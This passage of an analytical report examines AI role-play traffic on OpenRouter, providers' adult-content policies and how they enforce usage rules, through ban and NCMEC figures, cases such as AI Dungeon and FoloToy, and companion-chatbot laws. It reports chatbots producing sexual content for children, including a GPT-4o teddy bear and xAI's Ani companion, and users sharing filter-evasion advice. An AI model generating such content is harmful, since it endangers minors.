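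Businesses seem to switch less readily. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used only one model in any given month, and most of the others put over 90 percent of their usage on a single model. These figures probably overstate how loyal role-players are, because a company may have spent months testing its software with one model, while a hobbyist has much less invested.

DeepSeek's users, many of whom are role-players, seem to switch between models. Aubakirova and colleagues found that DeepSeek struggled to keep a stable group of early users, but some who left came back within a few months. We would expect this if people try several models and can easily return to an old one.

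However, customers' responses to prices suggest that something still hinders switching. In Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate, a host that raises its price for a model by 10 percent loses slightly more than 10 percent of its usage in the short run. If customers saw no difference between hosts and nothing hindered switching, nearly all of them would leave. The estimate covers all uses of AI, and Demirer and colleagues warn that they could not fully isolate the effect of price.

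### Who serves role-play

Closed models lost a large share of OpenRouter's role-play during 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues.

| Type of model | May 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | about 70% | 42% |
| Open-weight, developed outside China | 22% | 43% |
| Open-weight, developed in China | 8% | 15% (the remainder) |

The Chinese share for late 2025 is uncertain because the study's text and chart caption are inconsistent. The text implies 15 percent, but the caption describes open-weight role-play as roughly evenly divided between Chinese and other models, which would put the Chinese share at about 29 percent. In OpenRouter's role-play leaderboard for May 2026, a single DeepSeek model had 23.4 percent of the category, so the Chinese share had either grown by then or was already above 15 percent in late 2025.

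Role-play moved to open-weight models sooner than other uses did. In May, closed models' share of role-play was close to their average share of all OpenRouter traffic over the study's year, which was about 70 percent. By late 2025 they still had about two-thirds of all traffic but only 42 percent of role-play. Something specific to role-play or its users must explain the difference.

Closed models may have lost share without losing traffic. If total role-play grew by two-thirds between May and late 2025, 42 percent of the new total would equal 70 percent of the old one. OpenRouter was growing quickly, so closed models may have kept their existing role-play traffic but missed most of the growth. Missing that growth still means lost income, but it is weaker evidence that users were leaving because of strict enforcement.

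The study also describes what people used each developer's models for.

| Developer | Main uses on OpenRouter in 2025 | Change in role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Programming and technology, over 80% | Very small throughout |
| OpenAI | Programming and technology, 29% each by late 2025 | Fell significantly |
| xAI | Programming, often over 80% | Rose in late November |
| DeepSeek | Role-play, casual chat and entertainment, often over two-thirds | Remained dominant |
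| Qwen (Alibaba) | Programming, 40 to 60% | Rose in September and October, then fell |

These profiles only partly match the strictness of the rules. Anthropic bans sexual fiction and has little role-play traffic, as the argument predicts. But OpenAI's October 2025 policy had no general ban on sexual fiction about adults, and role-play still became a much smaller part of its traffic. Qwen and DeepSeek release open-weight models, which any host can offer without a filter, yet people mostly used Qwen for programming.

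### Why role-play moved

Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open-weight models appeal to role-players partly because they often have fewer content filters. They did not test this explanation, and it probably accounts for only part of the 28-percentage-point fall in closed models' share of role-play. Adult content made up 15.4 percent of role-play, so even if closed models had served all of it in May and none by late 2025, that would explain only about 15 of the 28 points.

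Refusals could have had a larger effect than this calculation suggests. Someone who wants a few explicit scenes may take all their chats to another model. Filters can also block violent stories, and the study's classifier probably missed chats that became explicit after an innocent opening.

Price is another likely reason, since many role-players pay for their own tokens. OpenRouter's *Best Roleplay (RP) & Creative Writing AI Models by Usage* lists prices for November 2026. At those prices, the 50-message chat from the earlier example, with a memory limit of 16,384 tokens, would cost about 3 cents on the latest version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $2.46 on Claude Opus 5.5, before any caching discounts.

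But some closed models are cheap. The same chat would cost about 6 cents on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. In 2025, Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash cost OpenRouter's customers $0.15 per million tokens, less than half as much as DeepSeek V3 0324, so someone who cared only about price could have stayed with a closed model.

Role-players may also have preferred how the newer open-weight models write. Aubakirova and colleagues say that developers were training models on dialogue and making characters more consistent. Demirer and colleagues found that role-play mostly runs on models with much lower benchmark scores than the models used for programming. These benchmarks measure prose poorly, so a model with a low score may still write the best dialogue.

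Free access can bring in role-players regardless of a model's rules. The late-November rise in role-play on xAI's models coincided with free access through some consumer apps. Free versions of open-weight models could have had a similar effect.

The 2025 data cannot separate these explanations because a new model can be cheaper, write better and refuse less from the day of its release. A better test would compare hosts that offer the same open-weight model at similar prices but with different filters. Demirer and colleagues already use price differences between hosts of the same model to estimate the effect of price. Researchers could also compare role-play traffic before and after a closed provider changes its rules.

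### Evidence from 2026

OpenRouter's overall traffic moved to open-weight models in 2026. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that they had 69.1 percent of the tokens attributed to named models in a recent week. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that the closed models of the four leading US developers had only 23 percent of OpenRouter's traffic by July. Usage of these closed models was still rising, which again shows that a provider can lose market share without losing traffic.

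Coding tools and general agents produced most of this traffic, and they rarely run into filters for sexual content, so open-weight models can evidently win customers on price and ability alone. This makes price a more plausible reason for the earlier shift in role-play, though it doesn't rule out refusals as a cause.

There is much less recent evidence on role-play itself. OpenRouter's November list ranks models by traffic from all uses, and Codesota (2026) gives no breakdown by model for Janitor AI. Some enthusiasts still choose closed models, such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon on SillyTavern.

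### What happens to refused chats

A single strict host can do little to stop people from using an open-weight model for prohibited chats, because they can try another host that serves the same model. Demirer and colleagues report that the number of inference hosts grew from 27 to 90 during 2025 and that some models were available from more than 20 of them.

Each lenient host may also gain little. If 20 hosts shared Janitor AI's OpenRouter traffic evenly, each would earn about $40,000 a month at the 2025 median price, before computing costs. Competition would tend to push that price down. A lenient host gains much more if most of the others are strict.

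Closed models are harder to replace. Users who can't get an explicit scene from Claude can choose a different model, but those who especially like Claude's writing may decide to follow the rules.

If every refused chat continued elsewhere, the overall harm might be the same, but refusing would still reduce the provider's own risk, because any resulting scandal would involve another company. A purely self-interested provider should therefore care where the chats go only if that affects its income or reputation.

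### OpenAI's plans for adult content

In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults who verified their age. Competition with xAI's Grok chatbot, which already offered explicit chats, may have influenced the decision, but this is a guess.

OpenAI never launched the feature. Republic World's *What Is ChatGPT's 'Erotic Mode'* reports that the company first planned to start allowing erotic content in December 2025 and later expected a dedicated mode in the first quarter of 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* reports that a spokesperson said in March that OpenAI was delaying it to work on things that were "a higher priority for more users", but still believed in "treating adults like adults".

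Later that month OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* reports that Ryan Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice president of product policy, had spoken out against it and that investors were worried. OpenAI was also dropping what it called "side quests" to focus on business products. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that, as of 6 September 2026, the feature had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

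Elgan (2026) reports in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that in August OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 with stricter limits on sexual content. Elgan argues that the launch shows OpenAI could remove harmful features for adults too but keeps them because they are profitable. That argument doesn't fit erotica, which OpenAI withheld even though it could have attracted paying customers.

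The plan was for ChatGPT, not the API, where OpenAI already had no general ban on adult fiction. The episode is better evidence of how OpenAI weighs consumer demand against its reputation than of how it enforces its API rules.

### xAI's companion characters

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did sell sexual chat. In July 2025 it added animated companions to the Grok app, including Ani, an anime-style woman who became sexually explicit once users reached a certain level of intimacy. Greenbot's *Grok's new AI companions include NSFW features still accessible to minors* reports that access cost $30 a month. The explicit content gave people a reason both to subscribe and to keep chatting.

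The New York Sun's *Elon Musk's Sexy AI Avatar Offers Suggestive Chats to Children* reports that a technology blogger found instructions telling Ani to "be explicit and initiate most of the time". If the instructions are genuine, xAI designed the character to steer conversations towards sex. Musk announced a third companion days after the launch, and xAI advertised for an engineer to work on such characters.

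Two US states have since alleged that competition led the company to weaken its safeguards. In November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and its subsidiary SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) over sexualised images made with Grok. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes Virginia's claim that the defendants deliberately removed standard safeguards to "push its lagging product" to tens of millions of new users.

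The lawsuits also concern the company's response to the scandal. In January 2026 it limited some of Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. The states argue that this failed to stop the harmful images and turned access to the tools into a source of revenue, according to Anews' *Grok child sexual abuse scandal* (2026). SpaceXSI says it promptly tightened its protections and acts against accounts that try to get around them.

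The claims are the most direct allegation that a developer weakened its safeguards to catch up with competitors, but no court has ruled on them yet. They concern image tools in consumer products, where the developer controlled both the model and the app. They do not show that the developer ignored violations by API customers to keep their business.

### Developers with little to gain from role-play

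Many large developers have good commercial reasons to avoid explicit role-play. Anthropic's models accounted for more than 60 percent of OpenRouter customers' spending on programming for most of the period covered by the 2025 study. Claude was used very little for role-play, so even doubling that use would have added little to Anthropic's income, while a scandal could have put off business customers.

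Competitors' lenient rules are also unlikely to attract many of those customers. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Claude Sonnet mainly replaced older versions and had little effect on usage of other companies' models. This suggests many customers specifically wanted Claude. OpenAI's decision to shelve erotica while it focused on business products is consistent with the same incentive.

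xAI is an important exception. Its OpenRouter traffic was also mostly programming, but it still launched sexual companions. A developer's current customers may matter less than where it hopes to grow, and xAI was also trying to attract consumers to Grok.

xAI's reputation did not prevent it from winning government work either. On the day the companions launched, the US Defense Department announced potential awards of up to $200 million for xAI and several competitors. Tech Times' *Elon Musk's xAI Faces Federal Lawsuit Over Grok AI* (2026) reports that Musk also secured a Pentagon deal for Grok despite the controversy over sexualised images. Other customers, such as schools and banks, may be less forgiving, but the threat to a developer's business is harder to demonstrate than it first appears.

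### Sexual content involving minors

Providers differ openly on adult content, and xAI has offered explicit chat as a paid feature. No major provider competes by allowing the sexualisation of minors. Anthropic and OpenAI both prohibit it, and SpaceXSI calls sexual content involving minors "abhorrent".

Competition could still weaken enforcement of these rules because false alarms drive away customers who have done nothing wrong. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of permitted requests, the chance of at least one false flag in a 50-message chat is

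1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 percent.

A provider that blocked every flagged request would then interrupt about two in five permitted chats of that length. The real share should be lower, because the calculation treats errors as independent when they probably cluster in the same chats.

Some of the people affected would switch to a provider with fewer interruptions. To keep them, a provider could make its classifier less sensitive or act on fewer flags, but more real violations would then get through. It could do this without changing its published policy, so outsiders would struggle to notice. A more accurate classifier would reduce the pressure to loosen enforcement. By the same calculation, a false-flag rate of 0.1 percent would affect about 5 percent of chats.

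Competing for adults who want explicit content can also put minors at risk if the safeguards are poor. The Grok app had a 12+ rating when xAI launched Ani. The New York Sun reports that an employee of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, found it easy to prompt Ani to describe herself as a child.

Grok's images raised similar concerns. Tech Times reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, another campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced millions of pornographic images in less than two weeks, including more than 20,000 involving children. Anews reports that Virginia's complaint also describes Grok's internal instructions as too permissive towards potentially harmful requests involving minors. If these allegations are correct, promoting sexual content to adults without safeguards that reliably excluded children was enough for the company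 to produce sexual content involving minors, even without competing for people who wanted it.

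## What the public record shows about enforcement

Providers enforce their usage policies, but they publish too little to show how they treat role-play customers. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI sent 126,597 child-safety reports to NCMEC, the US child-protection centre. Neither company's figures separate API customers from chatbot users, or role-play from other uses.

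OpenAI took all four of the best-known actions against role-play apps and similar products. These cases do not show that OpenAI was more lenient towards larger customers, but four publicised cases are too few to rule that out.

### Banned accounts

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of the accounts it bans. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million for January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous six months. The company reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and, in an earlier update, 1.1 million for the second half of 2024.

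Anthropic does not explain the jump. The latest total is about 63,000 bans a day. If staff spent 15 minutes on each one, Anthropic would need about 2,000 full-time reviewers, so software probably makes most of the decisions. A total this large could come from mass removal of fake accounts or from a campaign against people using Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

The total includes many bans that have nothing to do with content. In August 2025 Anthropic said the bans were for breaches of its usage policy. Since January 2026 it has also listed breaches of its consumer terms, commercial terms and rules on supported regions. Someone who used Claude for homework in an unsupported country could therefore be in the count. But the broader description doesn't explain the jump in 2026, because it already applied to the 1.45 million figure.

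Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about 11 percent of appeals, up from about 4 percent in the second half of 2024. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to correct them. The overturned bans equal 0.4 percent of all bans, but this is a poor measure of the error rate because most banned users did not appeal, and someone running a thousand fake accounts has little reason to.

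A count of banned accounts also doesn't show how large each customer was. Closing the account of an app with millions of users would add one to Anthropic's total, while banning 10,000 SillyTavern users who had supplied their own keys would add 10,000, an increase of less than 0.1 percent. The count leaves out warnings, filters and rate limits, which a provider has good reason to try first with a large customer.

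### Reports to NCMEC

Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. Hash-matching produced 12,614 of them, or 84 percent. A classifier for previously unknown material produced 2,018, and another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or similar dangers to a child. Anthropic does not explain the remaining 254.

Few of these reports are likely to come from role-play through the API. Anthropic describes the detection system as part of its own services, such as the Claude chatbot, and says it looks for material that users upload. A newly written story about an invented child would not match a known image and would not normally reveal a real child in danger.

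OpenAI reports more often. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for January to June 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. It doesn't give the number of banned accounts. The number of people involved may be much lower than the number of reports. In its report for the first half of 2025, OpenAI said it may report the same user or content more than once and that the total includes supplements to earlier reports.

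OpenAI sent about eight times as many reports as Anthropic, but report counts depend on more than how strict a company is. A company with more users, or more products that handle images, would send more reports under the same rules. A company that searched harder would also send more, so a high count can reflect either many violations or good detection.

| Company | Latest published figures | What they count | API customers shown separately? |
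|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11.4 million bans, January to June 2026 | Accounts banned for breaches of any of its main terms | No |
| Anthropic | 15,079 NCMEC reports, January to June 2026 | Mostly uploads that match known abuse material | No |
| OpenAI | 126,597 NCMEC reports, January to June 2026 | Reports, including repeats and supplements | No |
| Google | NCMEC reports for the company | Reports from Google's services, with no AI share | No |

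*OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a WIRED article from December 2025, notes that Google does not say what percentage of its reports relate to AI. Google also runs services such as email and file storage, so its total does not measure how it polices the Gemini API. xAI, DeepSeek, OpenRouter and the inference hosts that carry much of the role-play traffic do not appear to publish comparable figures for API customers.

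European law has not filled this gap in the public record. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, but Anthropic's covers only certain features of its Claude.ai website, so it would not cover a role-play app that buys Claude through the API.

### Four known cases

The cases below are useful because they show what a provider did to a particular customer. App stores have also removed companion apps, but they do not earn money from the tokens those apps use.

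| Case | Trigger | Who found it | Sanction | Time taken | Where the traffic went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon, 2021 | Players' stories sexualised children | OpenAI | OpenAI told the developer to act, and the developer added a filter | Unclear | Some players left for rivals, and the game later adopted other models |
| Project December, 2021 | Open-ended chatbots without the filters OpenAI wanted | OpenAI, after a newspaper article | OpenAI ended API access | About six weeks after the article | Other models |
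| Janitor AI, 2023 | Sexual role-play on OpenAI's models | Unclear | Reported cease-and-desist letter | Unclear | Probably the site's own model and other providers |
| FoloToy, 2025 | A children's toy discussed sex and dangerous objects | PIRG | OpenAI suspended API access | One to six days after PIRG's report | Disputed |

Latitude built its text adventure game AI Dungeon on OpenAI's GPT-3 model. WIRED reported in May 2021 that OpenAI's monitoring had found players generating sexual stories about children and that OpenAI had told Latitude to stop it. Latitude introduced a filter, which also blocked innocent text such as a mention of an eight-year-old laptop. Players objected to the false alarms and to staff reading their private stories, and some moved to NovelAI, a new service that ran open-weight models.

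The Latitude case is the only one of the four in which the provider's own monitoring is known to have uncovered the violation. It also shows why a provider might prefer a filter to a ban, since OpenAI kept Latitude as a customer and Latitude had to deal with the angry players.

Project December, a much smaller service run by the game designer Jason Rohrer, let people create and talk to chatbots. In July 2021 the San Francisco Chronicle published an article about a man who had used it to simulate his dead fiancée. New users arrived, and Rohrer asked OpenAI to raise his usage limit. By his account, which The Register reported that September, OpenAI responded by demanding filters and monitoring. He refused, and OpenAI ended his access.

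OpenAI asked for similar changes from Latitude, a well-known game company, and Rohrer, a lone developer. The outcomes differed because Latitude complied and Rohrer did not. Their importance as customers does not seem to have been decisive. However, both cases date from 2021, when OpenAI had far fewer API customers and could give each one more attention.

The Janitor AI case is the hardest to confirm. OpenAI reportedly sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in 2023, after the new site quickly attracted people who used OpenAI's models for sexual role-play. Neither company appears to have published the letter, so its exact demands are unclear. A letter would have made sense because the app's users supplied their own API keys, so OpenAI could not cut them all off by closing one account.

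It is also unclear how much the letter contributed to Janitor AI's later use of its own model and other providers, since OpenAI's prices and content filters would have given users reasons to leave anyway.

### What happened to FoloToy

FoloToy is a Singapore toymaker, so its case is evidence about role-play apps only by analogy. The case is still worth examining because journalists and researchers followed it for months after the ban.

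Kumma, a teddy bear sold for $99, talked to children using OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. The consumer group PIRG, which later tested how developers vet API customers, published its findings about the toy on 13 November 2025, according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. When researchers mentioned a sexual topic, the bear expanded on it and asked about the user's preferences. The Star's *AI teddy back on the market* (2025) reports that some of the test conversations lasted up to an hour.

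OpenAI quickly suspended FoloToy's access, though accounts differ on the date. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, an Ars Technica article, puts the suspension one day after the report. A story OPB carried on 20 November puts it "earlier this week", which would make the delay four to six days. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension, such as whether FoloToy could earn its access back.

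FoloToy also stopped selling the bear, but only briefly. It resumed sales later that month after what it called a full week of review and testing. At that point the accounts of which model it used began to conflict:

- FoloToy's website described its toys as "powered by GPT-4o", according to Gizmodo.
- The web portal where customers choose a model offered two versions of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's newest model at the time, as Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, reported.
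- The website said that the bear ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to The Star.

Gizmodo and Landymore both inferred that OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access. Neither company answered Landymore's question about it. The website may have been out of date, or FoloToy may have changed suppliers between the reports. Coze is a platform for building chatbots rather than a single model, so FoloToy's use of it would not be enough to show which company's model wrote the replies.

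PIRG checked again in March 2026 and found that FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1. OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Futurism suggests that FoloToy may have been lying, opened an account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. In the last case, the claim would still be false, because GPT-5.1 is a closed model.

Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. OpenAI could search for new accounts linked to FoloToy, although a reseller might hide the connection. R.J. Cross of PIRG argues that the public has an interest in knowing which AI model a product uses. If manufacturers had to disclose the model in a way its provider could confirm, a journalist could at least check whether a banned customer had returned.

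The bear also worked with a model from the French developer Mistral. Landymore reports that in PIRG's tests, that version told researchers where to find knives, pills and matches. A customer that has already connected several models can replace a banned one by changing the default setting, much as a role-player does on OpenRouter.

FoloToy was probably easier for OpenAI to act against than a role-play app would be. The toy was for children, so nobody had to establish a user's or a character's age. Researchers could buy it and record what it said, while role-play chats are usually private. FoloToy was also the API customer itself, so OpenAI had an account to suspend. The quick suspension is therefore best treated as an example of what OpenAI can do when the evidence is clear and the publicity is bad.

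### Violations that outsiders have found

The number of bans indicates how strict a provider is only when compared with the number of violations. *Character Flaws* (2025), a study by the online network analysis company Graphika, contains the largest public count related to role-play.

Graphika searched five sites for characters that were active on 31 January 2025: Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI. It found more than 10,000 chatbots labelled as sexualised minors or as offering role-play involving sexualised minors. Nearly all were on Chub AI, where it counted 7,140 labelled as sexualised female minors and about 4,000 labelled as underage and able to take part in sexual scenarios. Graphika does not say whether these groups overlap. The other four sites together had just over 100.

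The real difference between the sites may be smaller than the difference in these counts. Graphika found the characters by searching for relevant terms, so a site with clear labels would yield more results than one where creators disguise what they make. Graphika reports that creators use coded language and obscure characters' ages to avoid moderators. A site could lower its count by banning the obvious labels without removing all the characters.

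Some descriptions specified which models to use. Graphika says creators advertised access through the APIs of OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A Chub AI grooming scenario with 109,000 chats listed GPT-4 and two open-weight models, Goliath and Mixtral, as compatible. These labels are evidence that creators expected major developers' models to work for prohibited role-play.

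They do not prove that the models complied. Graphika's analysts did not talk to these characters, and a creator can recommend a model that refuses most of the time. The 109,000 chats may have used any of the listed models or a different one. Users can also download some characters and run them on their own computers, where no provider receives the text.

Dividing Anthropic's 690,000 bans from the first half of 2025 by Graphika's count therefore would not produce an enforcement rate. One character could lead to thousands of prohibited requests or none, and the bans cover every kind of misuse. The figures also measure different things, since providers ban accounts while websites remove characters. If users supply their own keys, a provider could ban everyone who used a character and the character's page could stay online.

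Still, the labels would have been easy for a provider to find. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could have searched the same sites and then looked for the characters' descriptions in API traffic, since apps send the description with every message. No provider appears to have published results from such a search. A provider may have searched privately and banned many of the users, or may never have searched at all.

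Graphika's work also suggests how users respond to stricter moderation. Graphika grouped Reddit posts about character chatbots by subject, using the 20,000 posts with the most engagement from each of eight forums. Two of the five main themes were recommendations for less restrictive sites and advice on getting around filters. Graphika also found people exchanging API keys, which would help a banned user return and make it harder for a provider to identify who sent a request.

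### How much developers disclose about enforcement

Enforcement data is scarce for other uses as well as role-play. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and identified 127 distinct restrictions on use, but found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce them. Readers can therefore learn in detail what a developer forbids, but may not be able to find out whether anyone has lost access for violating the policy.

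Openness has not improved overall since then. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scores large developers on what they publish about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may reflect a harder test, since the questions changed between editions. The paper reports that companies were especially secretive about how people use their models after release, which is the information needed to judge enforcement.

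Anthropic publishes a count of bans, which is more than many developers provide, but the count reveals nothing about large customers because it combines a spammer's fake accounts with a business that pays millions of dollars a year. Splitting the count by account type would be a small change and would not require Anthropic to identify anyone.

Developers have some reason to keep details private. A precise description of what triggers a ban would help people avoid one, and a list of banned companies could be unfair to those that later won an appeal. Developers could avoid both problems by publishing ban totals grouped by customer size and type of violation, provided each group is large enough to hide individual companies.

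### Are large customers treated more leniently?

OpenAI says its rules on minors apply to every developer, but that does not commit it to imposing the same penalties on all of them. Treatment of a large customer would be lenient if it were less likely to be sanctioned than a small customer with similar violations, or if its sanction were milder or came later.

The four cases suggest leniency toward popular apps only if one compares AI Dungeon and FoloToy alone. Latitude, whose AI Dungeon was one of the best-known uses of GPT-3, got a chance to add a filter, while FoloToy lost its access within days. But FoloToy's product posed a direct risk to children, and Rohrer's small project also got a chance to add filters. OpenAI's reported letter to Janitor AI is further evidence that popularity did not fully protect an app.

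None of the four customers is a good test of whether revenue affects enforcement, because how much each paid OpenAI is not public. An app with millions of users can still pay OpenAI little if most of them use the app's own model. Role-play revenue matters far more to small inference hosts than to OpenAI, but there are no comparable public cases about small hosts.

In 2025, OpenAI announced a partnership with Mattel, a larger company than Kumma's maker. As of that November, the two companies had not announced a product, and they said their first products would not be for children under 13. Without a Mattel toy that behaved like Kumma, there is no way to know whether OpenAI would have suspended Mattel as quickly.

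Comparing customers fairly is difficult even with full records. Suppose a small app sends 100,000 requests a month and 100 break the rules, while a large app sends 10 million and 2,000 break the rules. The large app has 20 times as many violations but only one-fifth the rate. A provider that bans the small app and warns the large one may be protecting its revenue, or it may be punishing the small app for moderating its users less well.

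A study would therefore have to account for both the number and the rate of violations. One way is to estimate

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b ln(N) + c ln(R) + d ln(S),

where p is the chance that the provider sanctions a customer in a given month, N is the customer's number of violations, R is its number of requests and S is what it spends. If d is negative, customers who spend more are less likely to face a sanction than customers with the same traffic and the same number of violations.

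A negative d would not prove that the provider was motivated by money. Large customers may respond to warnings faster, or the provider may avoid bans that would cut off many innocent users. The study would need to record warnings and how customers responded to them. It could also compare customers who have the same traffic but pay very different amounts because they use differently priced models.

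### Why the known cases are a poor sample

The press is more likely to notice when a provider bans a popular app than when it revokes a hobbyist's API key, because thousands of angry users complain in public about the ban, while the hobbyist may tell nobody. If a provider privately decides to tolerate a violation, journalists may have no event to report.

The following invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 small apps and 10 large ones break a provider's rules.

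| | Small apps | Large apps |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that break the rules | 1,000 | 10 |
| **Equal treatment:** provider sanctions 20% of each | 200 | 2 |
| Cases that become public (1% of small, 50% of large) | 2 | 1 |
| **Lenient treatment:** provider sanctions 20% of small and 10% of large | 200 | 1 |
| Cases that become public (1% of small, 100% of large) | 2 | 1 |

In both situations the public sees sanctions against two small apps and one large one. The lenient provider looks the same as the fair one because the press happens to report all of the lenient provider's large cases but only half of the fair provider's. Outsiders don't know these percentages, so they cannot tell from the list of known cases whether a provider is lenient or fair.

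Publicity can also cause a provider to sanction a customer. OpenAI suspended FoloToy after PIRG's report and reviewed Project December after the Chronicle's article had brought the service new users. These cases show how OpenAI reacts when a product becomes prominent, but a provider could respond to every scandal within a day and still ignore most of the violations its own software flags.

The lack of known cases from other companies is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic, Google or a small host may have cut off role-play apps, or persuaded them to add filters, without anyone reporting it. An app has little reason to announce that its supplier has accused it of breaking rules on minors.

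### The data needed for a proper test

A provider could answer the question with records it mostly has already. For each API customer, with names removed, researchers would need:

- the customer's monthly spending and number of requests;
- whether it is an app, an individual or an aggregator, and whether it mainly offers role-play;
- the number of violations in a random sample of its requests, with adult content and sexualised minors counted separately;
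- the date on which the provider first had evidence of a violation;
- every warning, filter, limit, suspension or ban, with dates and the results of appeals;
- any exception in its contract;
- its traffic after the sanction.

Someone other than the provider has to count the violations. A provider that rarely checks its largest customers will flag few violations among them, so researchers who relied on its flags would miss its leniency.

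Adult content is much easier to count independently than content that sexualises minors. Suppose 15.4 percent of a role-play app's requests are explicit, as in the earlier classifier example. A random sample of 1,000 requests would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 13 to 18 percent. If only 0.1 percent of requests sexualise a minor, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten such requests, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.05 to 0.18 percent.

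Anthropic would therefore be a good provider to study first. Its ban on sexual fiction applies even when the characters are adults, so researchers could test whether it enforces the ban equally on large and small customers without judging characters' ages. The results might not apply to the rules on minors, which a provider has stronger reasons to enforce.

The small number of large role-play apps also makes enforcement hard to study. A study would need about 200 violating customers in each group to reliably detect a difference between a 20 percent and a 10 percent chance of a sanction, but OpenRouter's role-play list had only 18 apps in May 2026. Researchers could include large customers from other industries or measure how long the provider took to respond to each violation, although repeated violations by one app would not count as independent cases.

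For zero-retention customers, an auditor would have to check a sample of requests as they arrived and record only the result. This would also limit how many private chats the auditor had to read or store.

Researchers could do part of the test without the provider's help by opening accounts, sending the same prohibited but lawful requests from each, and recording how the provider responds. This would work for customers who spend $12 a month. Imitating Janitor AI's OpenRouter traffic would cost about $810,000 a month at 2025 prices, so researchers would still need data from the providers to study how they treat their largest customers.

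## How law, app stores and payment companies change the incentives

Laws on companion chatbots mostly apply to the company that offers the app to the public, not to the provider that sells it tokens. App stores can remove an app but have no control over websites such as Janitor AI. Payment companies have more direct influence over providers, which need a way to charge their customers. The payment company Stripe completed its purchase of OpenRouter in November 2026.

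### Laws on companion chatbots

| Measure | Status | Who has to comply | Main duty towards minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Mostly in force since 1 January 2026 | Whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state | Break reminders, and limits on sexual images and on urging sexual acts |
| Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes | In force since 9 March 2026 | Internet services, including companion chatbots | Keep pornography and other restricted material from under-18s |
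| China's rules on services that simulate emotional relationships | In force since 15 July 2026 | Companies serving the public in mainland China | No virtual intimate relationships |
| Australia's Digital Duty of Care Bill | Passed by the lower house in October 2026 | Online services | Protection from chatbots that simulate intimacy and encourage dependence |

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) places its duties on the "operator", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that this covers more than the developers of chatbots, so an app company can't avoid the law by using someone else's model. But the definition does not seem to cover a model provider that only sells tokens, because the app company makes the platform available.

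SillyTavern is a harder case because its users run the app on their own computers, so the provider may be the only company serving them during the chat. Someone could argue that this makes the provider the operator. The provider could reply that a companion chatbot must be able to sustain a relationship across several interactions, and that the user's software supplies the character and the saved history.

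The law also does little about sexual text. An operator must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from showing a known minor sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Sexual role-play with a minor that is only text might involve neither. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the statute leaves open when an operator "knows" that a user is under 18, so an app that avoids learning its users' ages may have fewer duties.

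People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An app might fail to show each of 500 known minors 20 of the break reminders required every three hours. If a court counted each missed reminder as a separate violation, the app, not the provider, could owe $10 million in damages.

US federal action has so far focused on gathering information. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection regulator, ordered Character.AI and six other technology companies to explain how they protect minors, according to MEXC News' *Character.AI Halts Teen Chats After Tragedies* (2025). Such an order is not a finding that a company broke the law, but a similar one could still be useful against providers because it could ask for their records of violations and penalties among role-play customers.

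The following month, US senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and create criminal penalties for companies whose products for minors solicit or generate sexual content. A general-purpose API is not aimed at minors, so those penalties would apply more naturally to an app.

China's rules seem to have had a quicker effect on large companies. Singh reports that ByteDance and Alibaba responded by disabling human-like agents and customised-agent features in their apps. But the rules cover services for the public in mainland China, so they do not appear to prevent a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek from selling tokens to role-players abroad.

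### Australia's action on companion apps

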